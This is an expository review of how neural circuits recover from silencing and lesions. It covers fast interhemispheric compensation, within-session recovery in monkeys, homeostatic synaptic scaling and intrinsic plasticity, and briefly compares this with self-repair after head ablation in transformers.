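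Experiments that silence neurons with light can measure recovery over fractions of a second. In *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, Li, Daie and colleagues (2016) recorded from mice preparing a movement. The premotor cortex holds the plan in persistent activity until it is time to move. When the experimenters silenced much of this area in one hemisphere, the activity that drives the particular movement soon returned. It did not return when they silenced both hemispheres, so after one-sided silencing the information must have come from the other hemisphere. They also cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres between the hemispheres, and found that each hemisphere could maintain preparatory activity without the other.

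Chen, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *Modularity and robustness of frontal cortical networks*, studied this recovery in mice that felt a pole with their whiskers, waited 1.7 seconds, and then licked left or right depending on where the pole had been. During the wait, many neurons in both hemispheres fired at different rates before a left lick and a right lick. This difference, called selectivity, means the neurons carry information about the coming choice. After the experimenters briefly silenced one hemisphere, selectivity recovered by the end of the wait to an average of 2.24 spikes per second, compared with 2.87 on ordinary trials. The mice chose correctly 77.3% of the time, compared with 83.9% without silencing.

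New growth and synaptic scaling cannot act within 1.7 seconds. Short-term changes in synaptic strength can, so the experiment does not prove that every synapse stayed the same. Fast compensation is still the most likely explanation.

When the premotor cortex in one hemisphere is silenced, the other hemisphere preserves the plan and passes it back once its partner can fire again. Its neurons do not fire faster to replace the missing ones, as the survivors do in Barrett and colleagues' model. According to *Thalamus-driven functional populations in frontal cortex support decision-making*, silencing the premotor cortex in one hemisphere also silenced most neurons in the upper layers of the other and affected the deep layers less. The active hemisphere may be able to preserve the plan because most of its drive comes from sources other than the silenced hemisphere. In the same experiments, the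 thalamus provided stronger excitation than other cortical areas did, and silencing the thalamus reduced activity in every layer.

Activity can also recover without help from the other hemisphere. *Cerebellar Contribution to Preparatory Activity in Motor Neocortex* reports that disrupting the cerebellum disturbed preparatory activity in the premotor cortex, but the activity returned quickly afterwards, even when both sides had been disrupted. Other areas of cortex may have retained information about the situation and helped restore the activity.

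A circuit could recover fully without every neuron returning to its earlier firing rate. *Optimal anticipatory control as a theory of motor preparation* models a loop between the thalamus and the cortex that corrects only errors that would affect the coming movement. The model predicts that activity recovers selectively, in the patterns that affect the movement, which is consistent with what Li and colleagues found in mice.

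### Why a second copy is not enough

Both hemispheres encoded the choice in Chen and colleagues' mice, but not all of the mice recovered well. The experimenters silenced each hemisphere in turn in 39 mice and measured how much selectivity the other kept. In some mice, each hemisphere kept most of its selectivity when the other was silenced. In others, silencing the left hemisphere abolished selectivity in the right, while silencing the right had little effect on the left. When the experimenters silenced the dominant hemisphere in these mice, selectivity did not recover on either side.

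Experience seems to influence which hemisphere dominates. The mice used their right whiskers, which send touch signals to the left hemisphere. When Chen and colleagues trained other mice to use their left whiskers, the right hemisphere tended to dominate instead. A copy of the plan can serve as a backup only if it survives the loss of the original, which may depend on how the animal learned the task.

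There is a conflict here. A hemisphere should ignore its partner when the partner's signal is corrupt, but it needs the partner's help when its own signal is corrupt. To find out how mice manage both, Chen and colleagues fitted a model to ordinary trials, in which the choice signal $X$ of one hemisphere depends on its own past and on the signal $Y$ of the other:

$$X_{t+1} = a X_t + b\, Y_t$$

They fitted one value of $b$ for strong $X$ and another for weak $X$. In the fit, the other hemisphere had less influence when $X$ was strong.

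An example with invented numbers shows how this protects the plan. Suppose that at every step each hemisphere keeps 95% of its own signal and adds 5% of its partner's, or 30% if its own is below 5. Both signals start at 10. If light holds one at zero for four steps, the other falls only to 8.1. When the light goes off, the silenced hemisphere's signal is below 5, so it adds 30% of its partner's signal at each step and rises to 2.4, 4.6 and 6.7 over the next three steps.

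Chen and colleagues tested the idea by silencing one hemisphere late in the wait. The other hemisphere lost more of its selectivity on trials where its choice signal had been weak before the silencing. The mice with the largest difference between the two levels of influence also tended to perform better on ordinary trials, perhaps because the same arrangement protects the plan from the brain's own noise.

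Chen and colleagues found that $b$ can change without a change in the synapses in artificial recurrent networks, whose units feed back on one another. They trained networks with two halves on a version of the task and then silenced one half. The networks could recover, even though their training had included no silencing. This robustness depended on nonlinear units, connections between the halves that were weak from the start, and training that changed only the connections within each half. Without these conditions, some networks learned the task but did not withstand silencing.

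The robust networks also developed the state-dependent influence seen in the mice, although nobody had designed them to. In some of them, a strong activity pattern reinforced itself and resisted input from the other half, while a weak pattern was easily changed by it. The influence of one half on the other could therefore change even if the synapse-like weights between them stayed the same.

Backups can exist within one hemisphere too. In Morandell and Huber (2017), *The role of forelimb motor cortex areas in goal directed action*, mice felt one of two vibrations, waited one second, and then pushed or pulled a joystick. Silencing either of two forelimb areas alone during the wait did not significantly change their choices. When both were silenced, a measure of how well the mice distinguished the two vibrations fell from about 2.1 to 0.9. Each area may still have contributed a little on its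 own, since silencing it had a weaker effect in the same direction. During the vibration itself, silencing either area impaired the choice. The mice may have needed both areas to form the choice but only one to hold it.

### When the other hemisphere has to learn

Compensation was much slower in an experiment where the other hemisphere initially had little of the necessary signal. In *Interhemispherically dynamic representation of an eye movement-related activity in mouse frontal cortex*, Sato, Itokazu and colleagues (2019) trained mice to move their eyes towards a light. The relevant frontal area in each hemisphere mainly represents movements towards the opposite side. Among the neurons there that became more active just before an eye movement, 24.5% responded more before movements towards the opposite side and 7.5% before movements towards their own side.

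The experimenters suppressed this area in one hemisphere for one second at a time, starting as the target appeared. On the first day, eight mice moved their eyes in the affected direction within that second on 7.1% of suppressed trials, compared with 40.4% of unsuppressed ones. On most suppressed trials, they moved after the suppression ended. After about six days of suppression, they moved within the second on 44.5% of suppressed trials, close to the 52.7% on unsuppressed ones.

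Sato and colleagues then found that neurons in the opposite hemisphere had shifted their preference toward the recovered movement. Among 190 neurons there that preferred one direction before or after the training, the number that preferred the recovered movement rose from 18 to 69, while the number that preferred the other direction fell from 78 to 40. Mice that had the extra days of practice without suppression did not show this shift.

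The new preferences also mattered for behaviour. Four mice that had recovered still moved within one second on 55.7% of trials when the original area was suppressed, but on only 18.9% when both hemispheres were suppressed. Earlier work had found that suppressing this area in one hemisphere had no significant effect on movements towards the same side, so the opposite hemisphere had probably acquired a new role.

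The mice recovered through plasticity. They improved over days, and the new preferences were present when Sato and colleagues imaged the neurons without silencing. A change of state that depended on the silencing would have disappeared by then.

Recovery from permanent damage can follow a similar pattern over weeks. *Functional reorganisation and recovery following cortical lesions* reports that monkeys became worse at a memory task after a lesion in the left frontal cortex, but improved after about eight weeks. After a second lesion, in the right hemisphere, they recovered only weakly. The right hemisphere may have supported the first recovery, although the larger total damage could also explain why the second was weaker.

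Some cases fall between recovery in two seconds and recovery in several days, and these are harder to classify. For example, in *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination*, Fetsch, Odean and colleagues suppressed an area of the monkey brain that responds to visual motion, which produced a transient bias in the monkeys' judgments of direction.

### Feedback and a single forward pass

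The circuit that Barrett and colleagues describe corrects itself because its output feeds back as input. When neurons die, the surviving neurons fire extra spikes, which change the readout. Inhibition carries the new readout back to them, and their firing settles at a new rate. Because of this feedback, the circuit does not need a separate mechanism for each neuron that might die.

A single pass through a transformer has no such loop, so no layer can revise its own output. If a researcher ablates a head in the tenth of GPT-2 small's 12 layers, the MLP in that layer and the two layers after it can respond, but the first nine layers have already run. Any error that remains after the final layer goes uncorrected.

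Later layers could still make a limited correction. Suppose an ablation leaves a signal 150 units too low, and a later layer supplies 70% of the missing amount. The shortfall drops to 45, and another such layer would reduce it to 13.5. A recurrent circuit can repeat this correction through the same synapses for as long as the input lasts, whereas a transformer needs another layer for each repetition.

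The later layers also need a way to determine how large the signal should have been. In Barrett and colleagues' network, every surviving neuron still receives the original input. In a transformer, the residual stream must still contain the information, either because it was there from the start or because another component put it there. As in Chen and colleagues' mice, a second copy is of little use if it depends on the part the experimenter removed.

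A mouse's silenced hemisphere can recover once the light goes off, but an ablated head stays disabled throughout the forward pass. The rest of the network is closer to the hemisphere that keeps the plan while the other is silenced. That hemisphere maintains the plan without the other's input, through feedback within itself and with the thalamus. A transformer can keep information without such feedback, because whatever a component adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later component cancels it.

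Transformers have a form of feedback when they write text, since each new token becomes part of the input for the next pass. A model could use this feedback to correct an earlier mistake later in the text. But it cannot change the logits for a token it has already produced, and researchers usually measure self-repair in those logits.

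## Is recovery within a session learning?

In two monkey experiments, behaviour recovered within a single session while the tissue stayed suppressed. Neither experiment measured synapses, so the case for or against learning depends on what each explanation predicts.

### The MT and LIP experiments

Fetsch and colleagues studied the middle temporal area (MT), where neurons respond to visual motion and neighbouring neurons prefer similar directions. Two monkeys watched a patch of moving dots and reported with an eye movement whether the dots drifted left or right. Difficulty depended on coherence, the percentage of dots that moved together. On a random half of the trials, red light suppressed a cluster of neurons roughly 300 to 500 micrometres across for as long as the dots were visible.

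Over 23 sessions, the light made the monkeys choose the cluster's preferred direction less often. When it reduced firing by more than about 45%, it shifted choices as much as removing 2.1 percentage points of coherence in that direction would. The effect faded over tens of minutes. In the ten sessions with more than 800 trials, the shift was 3.5 points in the first 500 trials and 0.7 points after that, which was not significantly different from zero. The shift shrank even though the light still worked, reducing firing by 28% early in these sessions and by 40% later.

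The effect also depended on how long the dots were visible, which varied at random between 95 and 925 milliseconds. It was largely limited to displays shorter than about 350 milliseconds. In the first 500 trials, the shift was 4.7 points for short displays and 0.6 points for long ones. In their reply to the journal's reviewers, Fetsch and colleagues report that the initial effect was significant in each monkey, but its decline with practice and with display length was significant in only one.

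Jeurissen and colleagues silenced the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), where activity reflects the evidence for a coming eye movement, in four monkeys. They used muscimol in three of them. The fourth had an engineered receptor in LIP that quietened neurons when the monkey received the drug clozapine. Two monkeys judged the direction of moving dots, and the other two judged which of two targets had appeared first.

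In sessions with a clear bias during the first 100 trials, the monkeys initially got about 60% of trials right when the correct target was on the side opposite the silenced hemisphere, and 80 to 100% when it was on the same side. After 500 trials, the bias had nearly disappeared. Choosing sessions by their early bias probably exaggerates the decline a little, because some of that bias will have been due to chance. But the decline was statistically strong in three monkeys and borderline in the fourth.

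Recordings showed that LIP stayed silent throughout. At the end of the session, two of the monkeys still neglected one side in a different test. When offered a piece of fruit on each side of the mouth, they took the one on the side of the silenced hemisphere much more often than after control sessions.

The two experiments involved only four animals in total, because both monkeys from the MT experiment also took part in the LIP experiment.

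### Recovery within a trial

In balanced-network theory, surviving neurons correct a signal almost instantly. Suppression should then have had nearly as little effect with the shortest displays as with long ones, but its effect was largest with the shortest. A slower exchange of signals among neurons that takes about 300 milliseconds could still explain the recovery. Fetsch and colleagues recorded at the suppressed site, so they could not see whether neurons elsewhere fired more.

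Another explanation is that evidence from late in the display outweighs evidence from the beginning. A simple model shows why this is not enough. Let evidence build up at a rate proportional to $C - b$, where $C$ is the coherence in the preferred direction and $b$ is the distortion from the light. After time $T$, the total is proportional to

$$T\,(C - b)$$

The two choices are equally likely when $C = b$, however long the display lasts. Giving more weight to late evidence does not change this, because the light distorted that evidence too.

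Suppose instead that after a time $t_0$ the brain starts to use neurons that the light does not affect. The total is then proportional to $TC - t_0 b$, and the shift in choices is $b\,t_0/T$. If $b$ is 4.7 points and $t_0$ is 300 milliseconds, a 600-millisecond display should shift choices by 2.35 points. The measured shift for long displays was only 0.6 points. The estimates are imprecise, but this suggests that the brain also discounted the early evidence. Late evidence can therefore explain the result only if it comes from an unaffected source.

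Feedback from reward cannot correct a choice within the same trial, because the reward comes afterwards. The remaining explanation is that the brain switches to another source of visual information, such as the rest of MT or a neighbouring visual area. Fetsch and colleagues favour this explanation but call it speculative. They suggest that the drop in activity itself triggers the switch, which takes a few hundred milliseconds at first. Later in the session, they suggest, the other source is available from the start of the trial, so the drop no longer impairs choices even when the display is short.

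Hou, Laamerad and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex*, report a result consistent with such a delay. Muscimol in MT made two monkeys less sensitive to motion that typically lasted only 67 milliseconds, which would leave little time for a switch. But they did not compare longer displays, and they note that the effects of silencing MT vary with the task, the training and the stimuli.

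Mice show a similar pattern over a longer interval. *Cortical feedback loops bind distributed representations of working memory* reports that silencing a premotor area at the start of a delay caused more errors when the delay was shorter than 1.6 seconds, but not when it was longer. Silencing a visual area caused more errors at both short and long delays. The premotor area's activity recovered after the silencing ended, apparently with help from the visual area. In the monkeys, the light stayed on until the dots disappeared, so the suppressed neurons themselves had no such chance to recover.

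The recovery within a trial is the best candidate for fast compensation in these experiments, but short-term synaptic changes could also be fast enough to produce it.

### Recovery over a session

An instant adjustment cannot explain gradual improvement over hundreds of trials. In the MT experiment, the light went off after every display, and half the trials had no light. A change in activity that depended on the light would have had to start again each time, so some other change must have persisted from one suppressed trial to the next.

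The timing of the LIP experiment also suggests that the decline in bias needed practice at the task. The three monkeys that received muscimol watched cartoons during the infusion, and testing began at least an hour after it started. Surviving neurons had plenty of time to adjust before testing, yet the bias was still large in the first 100 trials. The extra time that passed during testing may also have helped.

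Two results count against the explanation that the monkeys learned to rely more on the later part of each display. By late in the session, the light no longer had a clear effect even on short displays. In the LIP experiment, the bias also faded in the monkeys that judged the order of two targets, a task with no long stream of evidence to reweight.

Feedback from reward is a more plausible cause in LIP. The bias led to errors, which made the monkeys miss out on juice, and in the dot task each error also brought a five-second wait. The fruit test fits this explanation, because the monkeys got a treat whichever side they chose, so they had no reason to correct their neglect. But they also had much less practice at that test, with only 8 to 16 offers of fruit per session.

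Reward explains the MT results less well. The monkeys earned about 4% more reward on trials with the light than on trials without it, because the bias was small and their sensitivity to motion rose slightly. Fetsch and colleagues also looked at earlier data from one of the monkeys, in which electrical stimulation had biased choices towards the stimulated neurons' preferred direction. That bias stayed stable throughout the session, even though it too would have caused errors. They cannot tell whether the difference comes from silencing neurons rather than exciting them, or from using light rather than electricity.

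The two experiments may also require different corrections. LIP stayed silent for the whole session, so a monkey could remove its bias by learning a general preference for the neglected side, without any other area taking over LIP's function. A general preference would not have helped in the MT experiment, because it would shift choices equally with and without the light, leaving the gap between them unchanged. Since the gap closed, later areas must have come to rely less on the suppressed cluster, or to respond differently when it fell silent.

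### Does another area take over?

Brain scans show that other areas change their activity while LIP is silent. In *Functional imaging reveals rapid reorganization of cortical activity after parietal inactivation*, Wilke, Kagan and Andersen (2012) injected muscimol into LIP in the right hemisphere of two monkeys. When free to choose between a left and a right target, one monkey chose the right target 68% of the time, up from 46% in control sessions, and the other chose it 64% of the time, up from 28%.

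When the monkeys nevertheless chose the left target, several frontal, parietal and temporal areas in both hemispheres were more active before the choice than in control sessions. *Combining brain perturbation and neuroimaging in non-human primates* describes a second study in which silencing LIP raised activity in both hemispheres, most in the frontal eye field, which helps control eye movements.

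These increases may be compensation, but the scans show only that they accompany choices towards the affected side. Activity in other areas can also change quickly without correcting a deficit. *Rapid and Bihemispheric Reorganization of Neuronal Activity in Premotor Cortex* reports that when muscimol silenced the motor cortex of monkeys, premotor neurons in both hemispheres changed their activity as the monkeys' movements became impaired.

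If another area has taken over, silencing it as well should bring the bias back. Jeurissen and colleagues list several candidates, including the unsilenced part of LIP, LIP in the other hemisphere and the frontal eye field, but did not test any of them. Even if the bias did return, that would show where the compensation happens, but not whether synapses there had changed.

### From one session to the next

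In the three monkeys that received muscimol, the early bias weakened from one session to the next, even though the drug silenced LIP every time. This part of the improvement outlasted the drug, so it was plastic recovery.

The monkeys kept only part of their improvement between sessions. The bias had nearly gone by the end of an early session but returned, smaller, at the start of the next. The decline within a session could be the first stage of a lasting change that partly fades, or it could be a separate, temporary process. Jeurissen and colleagues detected no improvement across sessions in the fourth monkey, but they had varied its dose of clozapine, and the dose strongly affected the bias.

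An experiment on mouse primary visual cortex (V1) shows how a stored change can depend on the brain's current state. In *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits*, 13 mice had to detect faint patterns while light silenced V1 on a third of trials. After six days, they were still impaired on those trials. The experimenters then kept the light on throughout each session. The mice did not recover significantly in the first half-session of continuous silencing, but by the next day their detection threshold was close to normal.

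The mice performed about as well at the start of each session of continuous silencing as they had at the end of the last, even though V1 worked normally between sessions. They had apparently learned to use another source of visual information. When the experimenters returned to silencing V1 on only a third of trials, the deficit reappeared on those trials within a day. The mice seem to have used the other source only when V1 was continuously silent.

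The monkeys in the MT experiment did compensate for intermittent suppression, perhaps because the light affected only a small cluster and left most of MT working.

### Tests that could separate rerouting from learning

Several experiments could help show whether recovery within a session comes from rerouting through fixed synapses or from rapid learning that changes them.

| Test | Expected with fixed synapses | Expected with rapid synaptic learning |
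|---|---|---|
| Reward both choices equally | Recovery continues, unless the activity itself tracks reward | Recovery stops if reward drives it |
| Block plasticity | Recovery continues | Recovery slows or stops, if the block reaches the right synapses |
| Silence the area for an hour before any practice | Recovery is complete by the first trial | Recovery begins with practice |
| End the silencing abruptly | Behaviour soon returns to normal | An opposite bias may appear and then fade |
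| Silence the area again days later | The initial deficit is just as large | The initial deficit may be smaller |

Jeurissen and colleagues already have partial evidence from the third and fifth tests, and both results favour learning. The fourth test would work better with light than with muscimol, which wears off slowly. The V1 experiment shows that a quick return to old behaviour would not rule out learning, because an animal may store an alternative and stop using it.

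Neither monkey experiment removed the link between correct choices and reward. One monkey in the LIP experiment received juice for only about one in three correct choices, and only that monkey's decline was statistically borderline. This would be expected if scarcer reward slowed learning, but the evidence comes from one animal, which could still tell from the wait after each error that it was wrong. Wilke and colleagues rewarded either choice equally, so a version of their task with many more trials could show whether the bias fades when it doesn't reduce reward.

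The second test has a precedent in mice. Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*, trained mice to choose between two water spouts whose chances of reward changed every 60 to 80 trials. They used light to block CaMKII, an enzyme that many synapses need to strengthen. They blocked it in the orbitofrontal cortex, a frontal area involved in judging value. The block slowed learning across 30 training sessions, but it had no detectable effect on how mice that had already mastered the task adjusted to recent rewards. Silencing the area's neurons largely abolished that adjustment.

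The trained mice therefore needed activity in this area to follow the changing rewards, but they did not need this form of plasticity there. Hattori and colleagues could not exclude other forms of plasticity, such as short-term changes in transmitter release. The same method could test whether monkeys recover from LIP inactivation while CaMKII is blocked in the areas that might compensate. If the bias still faded within a session but no longer weakened across sessions, the two declines would have different causes.

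Hattori and colleagues also trained artificial recurrent networks on the task and kept their weights fixed during each session of 500 trials. The trained networks still adjusted their choices to recent rewards, because their activity carried a record of earlier choices and outcomes. A monkey's brain might overcome a bias the same way. Psychologists would reasonably call that learning, but it would also be fast compensation, because no synapse would have changed.

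## What do homeostatic changes add over hours and days?

Inactivation experiments often end within hours, but after a lesion, researchers usually wait days or weeks before testing an animal. In that time, its neurons can change how strongly they respond to their remaining inputs. These changes are homeostatic when they bring a neuron's activity back towards its usual level. They don't require practice or reward, so an animal may recover without learning anything about its task. They still count as plastic recovery because they alter synapses or excitability.

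### Synaptic scaling

A neuron that has been silent for a day or two can strengthen its excitatory synapses, and one that has been too active can weaken them. In the simplest form of synaptic scaling, the neuron multiplies the strength $w_i$ of every such synapse by the same factor:

$$w_i' = \alpha\, w_i$$

Gina Turrigiano and her collaborators reported synaptic scaling in 1998 in cortical neurons grown in a dish. They measured miniature currents, which flow when a synapse releases a packet of transmitter without a nerve impulse. Larger currents indicate a stronger synapse. After they blocked activity for a long time, the miniature currents were larger. When they instead blocked inhibition, the neurons at first fired faster than normal, but over 48 hours the miniature currents shrank and firing returned close to its usual rate. According to *Excitatory-Inhibitory Homeostasis and Diaschisis*,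 scaling can keep average firing rates stable without disrupting the faster fluctuations that carry information.

*Calcineurin Mediates Synaptic Scaling Via Synaptic Trafficking of Ca2+-Permeable AMPA Receptors* reports a later experiment in which tetrodotoxin, a poison that blocks nerve impulses, silenced mouse neurons for 48 hours. The average miniature current grew from 19.7 to 28.0 picoamperes, so $\alpha$ was about 1.42. Suppose a neuron has three synapses with strengths of 10, 20 and 30. Multiplying them by 1.42 gives 14.2, 28.4 and 42.6, so the third is still three times as strong as the first. Adding 8.4 to each would raise the average by the same amount, but would give 18.4, 28.4 and 38.4, making the third only 2.1 times as strong as the first. Multiplication therefore makes the neuron more sensitive while preserving what it has learned about how much each input matters relative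 to the others.

Real neurons may not follow this rule exactly. In *GABAergic synaptic scaling is triggered by changes in spiking activity*, researchers ranked the miniature currents of silenced and normal cultures from smallest to largest and divided one list by the other. Scaling by a common factor would give the same ratio throughout, but the ratio rose across at least three quarters of the range. Stronger synapses seem to have gained proportionally more, which would exaggerate a neuron's existing preferences. However, the method compares different cells, so it cannot show how any one synapse changed. *Homeostatic Plasticity Studied Using In Vivo Hippocampal Activity-Blockade* also reports no common factor after tetrodotoxin silenced the hippocampus of living animals, where excitatory miniature currents increased in juveniles but not in adults.

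Larger miniature currents do not always mean stronger signals between neurons. Gerkin, Nauen and colleagues (2013), in *Homeostatic regulation of spontaneous and evoked synaptic transmission in two steps*, silenced young hippocampal neurons in culture for one to four days. The miniature currents grew from 11.6 to 15.6 picoamperes. But when the experimenters made one neuron fire, the current in a connected neuron averaged about 158 picoamperes whether or not they had silenced the culture. A difference appeared only after they stimulated the network into activity again, when 42% of the possible connections they tested worked in the previously silenced cultures, compared with 27% in the controls.

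### Intrinsic plasticity

A neuron can also become easier to excite while its synapses stay the same. In intrinsic plasticity, it changes the number or properties of its ion channels, the pores through which charged particles cross its membrane. If it removes channels that are open at rest, less of the incoming current leaks out, and the membrane's resistance $R$ rises. In the simplest case, a steady current $I$ changes the voltage by

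$$\Delta V = I R$$

A current of 0.1 nanoamperes across a resistance of 100 megaohms raises a neuron's voltage by 10 millivolts. If the neuron needs a rise of 15 millivolts to fire, it does not fire. With a resistance of 150 megaohms, the same current raises the voltage by 15 millivolts, which is enough. The neuron would also fire at the original resistance if its threshold fell to 10 millivolts.

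*Homeostatic plasticity and burst activity are mediated by hyperpolarization-activated cation currents* links homeostatic adjustments in cultured neurons to two kinds of channel: one that opens when the cell's voltage becomes more negative and one that admits calcium. *Rem2 stabilizes intrinsic excitability and spontaneous firing in visual circuits* reports that deleting the gene for the protein Rem2 increased spontaneous firing in slices of mouse visual cortex from 0.15 to 0.52 spikes per second. Rem2 affects both synapses and excitability, which neurons appear to adjust to keep their firing near a set point.

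### Firing after a loss of vision

In living animals, firing can recover while the deprivation continues. When researchers closed one eye of young rats, firing in the visual cortex fell over the first two days, then returned to its earlier level over the next two or three with the eye still shut. *Variance and invariance of neuronal long-term representations* (Clopath, Bonhoeffer and colleagues, 2017) describes recordings of individual neurons through this period, in which each neuron returned to roughly its own earlier rate. The neurons were in the part of the visual cortex that receives input only from the closed eye, so the open eye could not have replaced the missing signals directly.

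*Synaptic scaling and homeostatic plasticity in the mouse visual cortex in vivo* (2013) reports that activity in the visual cortex dropped after retinal lesions and then rose gradually over 48 hours, and that synaptic scaling accompanied the rise.

Barnes, Sammons and colleagues (2015), in *Subnetwork-Specific Homeostatic Plasticity in Mouse Visual Cortex In Vivo*, found a different mechanism in adult mice. They removed one eye and imaged the same neurons in layers 2 and 3 of the cortex, near the surface, from the day before until three days after. Average activity fell within a day and recovered over 48 to 72 hours, but only 52% of the excitatory neurons that had responded to visual stimuli recovered. The other 48% were inactive after three days, compared with 32% in control mice. Inhibitory neurons did not recover.

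Barnes and colleagues found that the excitatory neurons in these layers had lost inhibitory synapses. They found no change in the layers' excitatory synapses or in the neurons' excitability. The balance had already shifted towards excitation 24 hours after the operation, before activity recovered, so the loss of inhibition may have helped cause the recovery.

The mice had not regained any vision through these neurons. The recovered neurons were as active in darkness as in light and responded to visual stimuli no more often than expected by chance. A neuron can therefore return to its usual firing rate without regaining the information its firing used to carry.

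Activity does not always recover. Vasalauskaite, Morgan and Sengpiel crushed one optic nerve in mice about a year old (*Plasticity in Adult Mouse Visual Cortex Following Optic Nerve Injury*, 2019). Spontaneous activity in the same layers fell from a median of 0.85 events per minute to 0.3 within two days and was still low after two weeks. These mice were lightly anaesthetised during imaging, while those in the eye-removal experiment were awake on a treadmill. The anaesthetic, the mice's age or the type of injury could explain the different result.

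### Two weeks without whiskers

Glazewski, Greenhill and Fox (2017), in *Time-course and mechanisms of homeostatic plasticity*, measured how the barrel cortex changes over a longer period. They trimmed all the whiskers on one side of young mice's faces. After 1, 3, 7 or 14 days, they glued whiskers back onto the stubs and moved them one at a time to test how the deprived cortex responded to a normal stimulus. In a second experiment, they trimmed a single row of whiskers and studied regular-spiking neurons in layer 5, along with bursting neurons in the same layer, which fire rapid groups of spikes.

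The table gives each measurement as a percentage of its value in untrimmed mice. The layer 2/3 columns show spikes in response to a neuron's main whisker, and the layer 5 columns show the size of miniature currents.

| Time since trimming | Layer 2/3, ordinary strain | Layer 2/3, strain that lacks scaling | Layer 5, regular-spiking cells | Layer 5, bursting cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | Not measured | Not measured | About 74% | 79% |
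| 1 day | 48% | 62% | Not measured | Not measured |
| 3 days | 80% | 74% | About 61% | 103% |
| 7 days | 127% | 61% | Not measured | Not measured |
| 10 days | Not measured | Not measured | About 90% | 131% |
| 14 days | 135% | 57% | Not measured | Not measured |

In the ordinary strain, the layer 2/3 response halved within a day and was above normal after a week. The mice recovered at different speeds, and on day 3 one had reached 130% of normal while another was still at 48%. In the other strain, whose visual cortex is known to lack synaptic scaling, the response never recovered. This is good evidence that scaling contributes to the recovery, although the strains may differ in other ways.

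Some of the change came from layer 4, which supplies layer 2/3 with much of its input. Glazewski and colleagues estimated how much by dividing the layer 2/3 response by the layer 4 response. In the ordinary strain, this ratio fell from 0.70 to 0.40 on day 3 and was back at 0.70 on day 7. Layer 2/3 itself therefore took about a week to recover, and the partial recovery on day 3 came largely from layer 4. In the strain that lacks scaling, the ratio fell from 0.78 to 0.49 by day 14. These estimates are rough because none of the changes in layer 4 was individually statistically significant.

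In layer 5, the bursting cells recovered within three days, while the regular-spiking cells took about ten. The regular-spiking cells' responses to the trimmed whiskers followed the same course as their synapses, falling from 0.12 spikes per stimulus to 0.03 on day 3 and returning to 0.11 by day 10. But the cells' spontaneous firing was still low on day 10.

### A synapse that adjusts within minutes

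Homeostatic changes can also be much faster, as when a fly's nerve makes up, within about ten minutes, for a toxin that partly blocks the muscle's receptors. Neuroscientists call this presynaptic homeostasis, because the change is in the cell that sends the signal. The muscle's response is roughly

$$\text{response} = m\, q$$

where $m$ is the number of packets of transmitter that one nerve impulse releases, and $q$ is the muscle's response to one packet. To take invented numbers, 40 packets with an effect of 1 each produce a response of 40. If the toxin halves the effect of each packet, the response drops to 20. It returns to 40 once the nerve releases 80 packets, even though the receptors are still half blocked.

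This is plastic recovery despite its speed, because the amount of transmitter a nerve impulse releases is part of the synapse's strength. The fly synapse would respond differently to an identical impulse before and after the adjustment.

Mammalian neurons can make a similar change. Gerkin and colleagues cite direct measurements in which long silencing made impulses more likely to release transmitter. If synapses in a monkey's cortex could adjust as quickly as the fly's, they would have enough time to do so during one session of inactivation. A recovery over minutes could then be homeostatic, without the monkey having learned from its errors.

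### The tissue that a lesion study tests

Cutting some of a neuron's inputs can strengthen those that remain, probably through the same mechanism as silencing the neuron with a drug. In *Entorhinal Denervation Induces Homeostatic Synaptic Scaling of Excitatory Postsynapses*, experimenters cut the input from the neighbouring entorhinal cortex in slices of mouse hippocampus, and the remaining excitatory synapses became stronger. In intact slices, two days of the silencing drug tetrodotoxin also strengthened the synapses, but the drug had no significant further effect in the cut slices.

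Suppose a neuron receives 10 units of excitation from area A and 10 from area B. A lesion of area A leaves it with 10. Over the following days, the neuron doubles the strength of its remaining synapses and receives 20 units again. An experimenter who tests the neuron two weeks after the lesion will find normal activity and might conclude that area A contributed nothing. The experimenter would also measure twice as much influence from area B as before the lesion, because the surviving synapses have changed.

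The result can therefore depend on when the test takes place. In Glazewski and colleagues' ordinary mice, responses in layer 2/3 were half as strong as normal one day after the whiskers were lost, but a third stronger than normal after two weeks. Even the one-day test does not isolate the immediate effect of the loss. Synapses in layer 5 had already weakened after 12 hours, so plasticity can also cause part of an early deficit.

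An area far from the damage may not be a safe comparison either. Orczyk and Garraghty describe mice that spent a week without vision, either in darkness or after losing both eyes. Miniature excitatory currents grew in the visual cortex and shrank in the barrel cortex, even though the mice moved their whiskers as before.

Behaviour can return during this period without practice. *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015) reports an example in zebra finches. A brain area called HVC controls the timing of a finch's song and receives excitation from a smaller area, Nif. Five birds sang within about 20 minutes of an injection of muscimol into Nif, but their songs were severely degraded. Five others, with permanent lesions of Nif on both sides, first sang two days after surgery, and their songs that day were similar to those from before. They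 could not have relearned the song through practice, because they had not sung in between.

Otchy and colleagues also recorded from HVC in four more birds while they destroyed Nif on one side. Spontaneous activity in HVC dropped sharply and then recovered with a time constant of 3.4 hours. If the recovery was exponential, about 5% of the deficit would remain after ten hours. The birds' songs returned to normal by the second day. By the third day, HVC's activity during song differed from its pattern before the lesion by no more than the normal drift in such recordings. These four birds sang while they recovered, so the evidence against practice as the explanation comes from the birds with lesions on both sides.

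Otchy and colleagues conclude that HVC normally needs excitation from Nif to produce the song but can do so without it after adjusting. In their computer model, HVC recovered similarly whether its neurons changed their firing threshold, resistance or synaptic strength. The experiment is therefore consistent with homeostatic plasticity but does not identify the mechanism, and Otchy and colleagues do not rule out other explanations.

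In *The Song Must Go On*, Poole, Markowitz and Gardner (2012) cut through HVC itself and also saw song recover within days, even in birds that were deaf or had been kept from singing. But a normal song does not prove that the underlying activity is normal. When researchers permanently silenced inhibitory cells in HVC in another experiment on zebra finches, the song degraded and then fully recovered, but HVC activity was still abnormal two months later.

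### When compensation overshoots

A homeostatic change that compensates for lost input can leave a circuit too excitable when the input returns. Suppose a neuron loses half its input and doubles the strength of its synapses. If the full input comes back, the neuron receives twice its normal excitation until the synapses weaken again.

Torrado Pacheco, Bottorff and Turrigiano (2021), in *Sleep promotes downward firing rate homeostasis*, reopened an animal's closed eye and recorded from its visual cortex. Firing rose above its normal level within 24 hours and later fell back towards each neuron's own set point. They link the rise to Hebbian plasticity after vision returned. Leftover scaling would cause a similar overshoot, so both could contribute.

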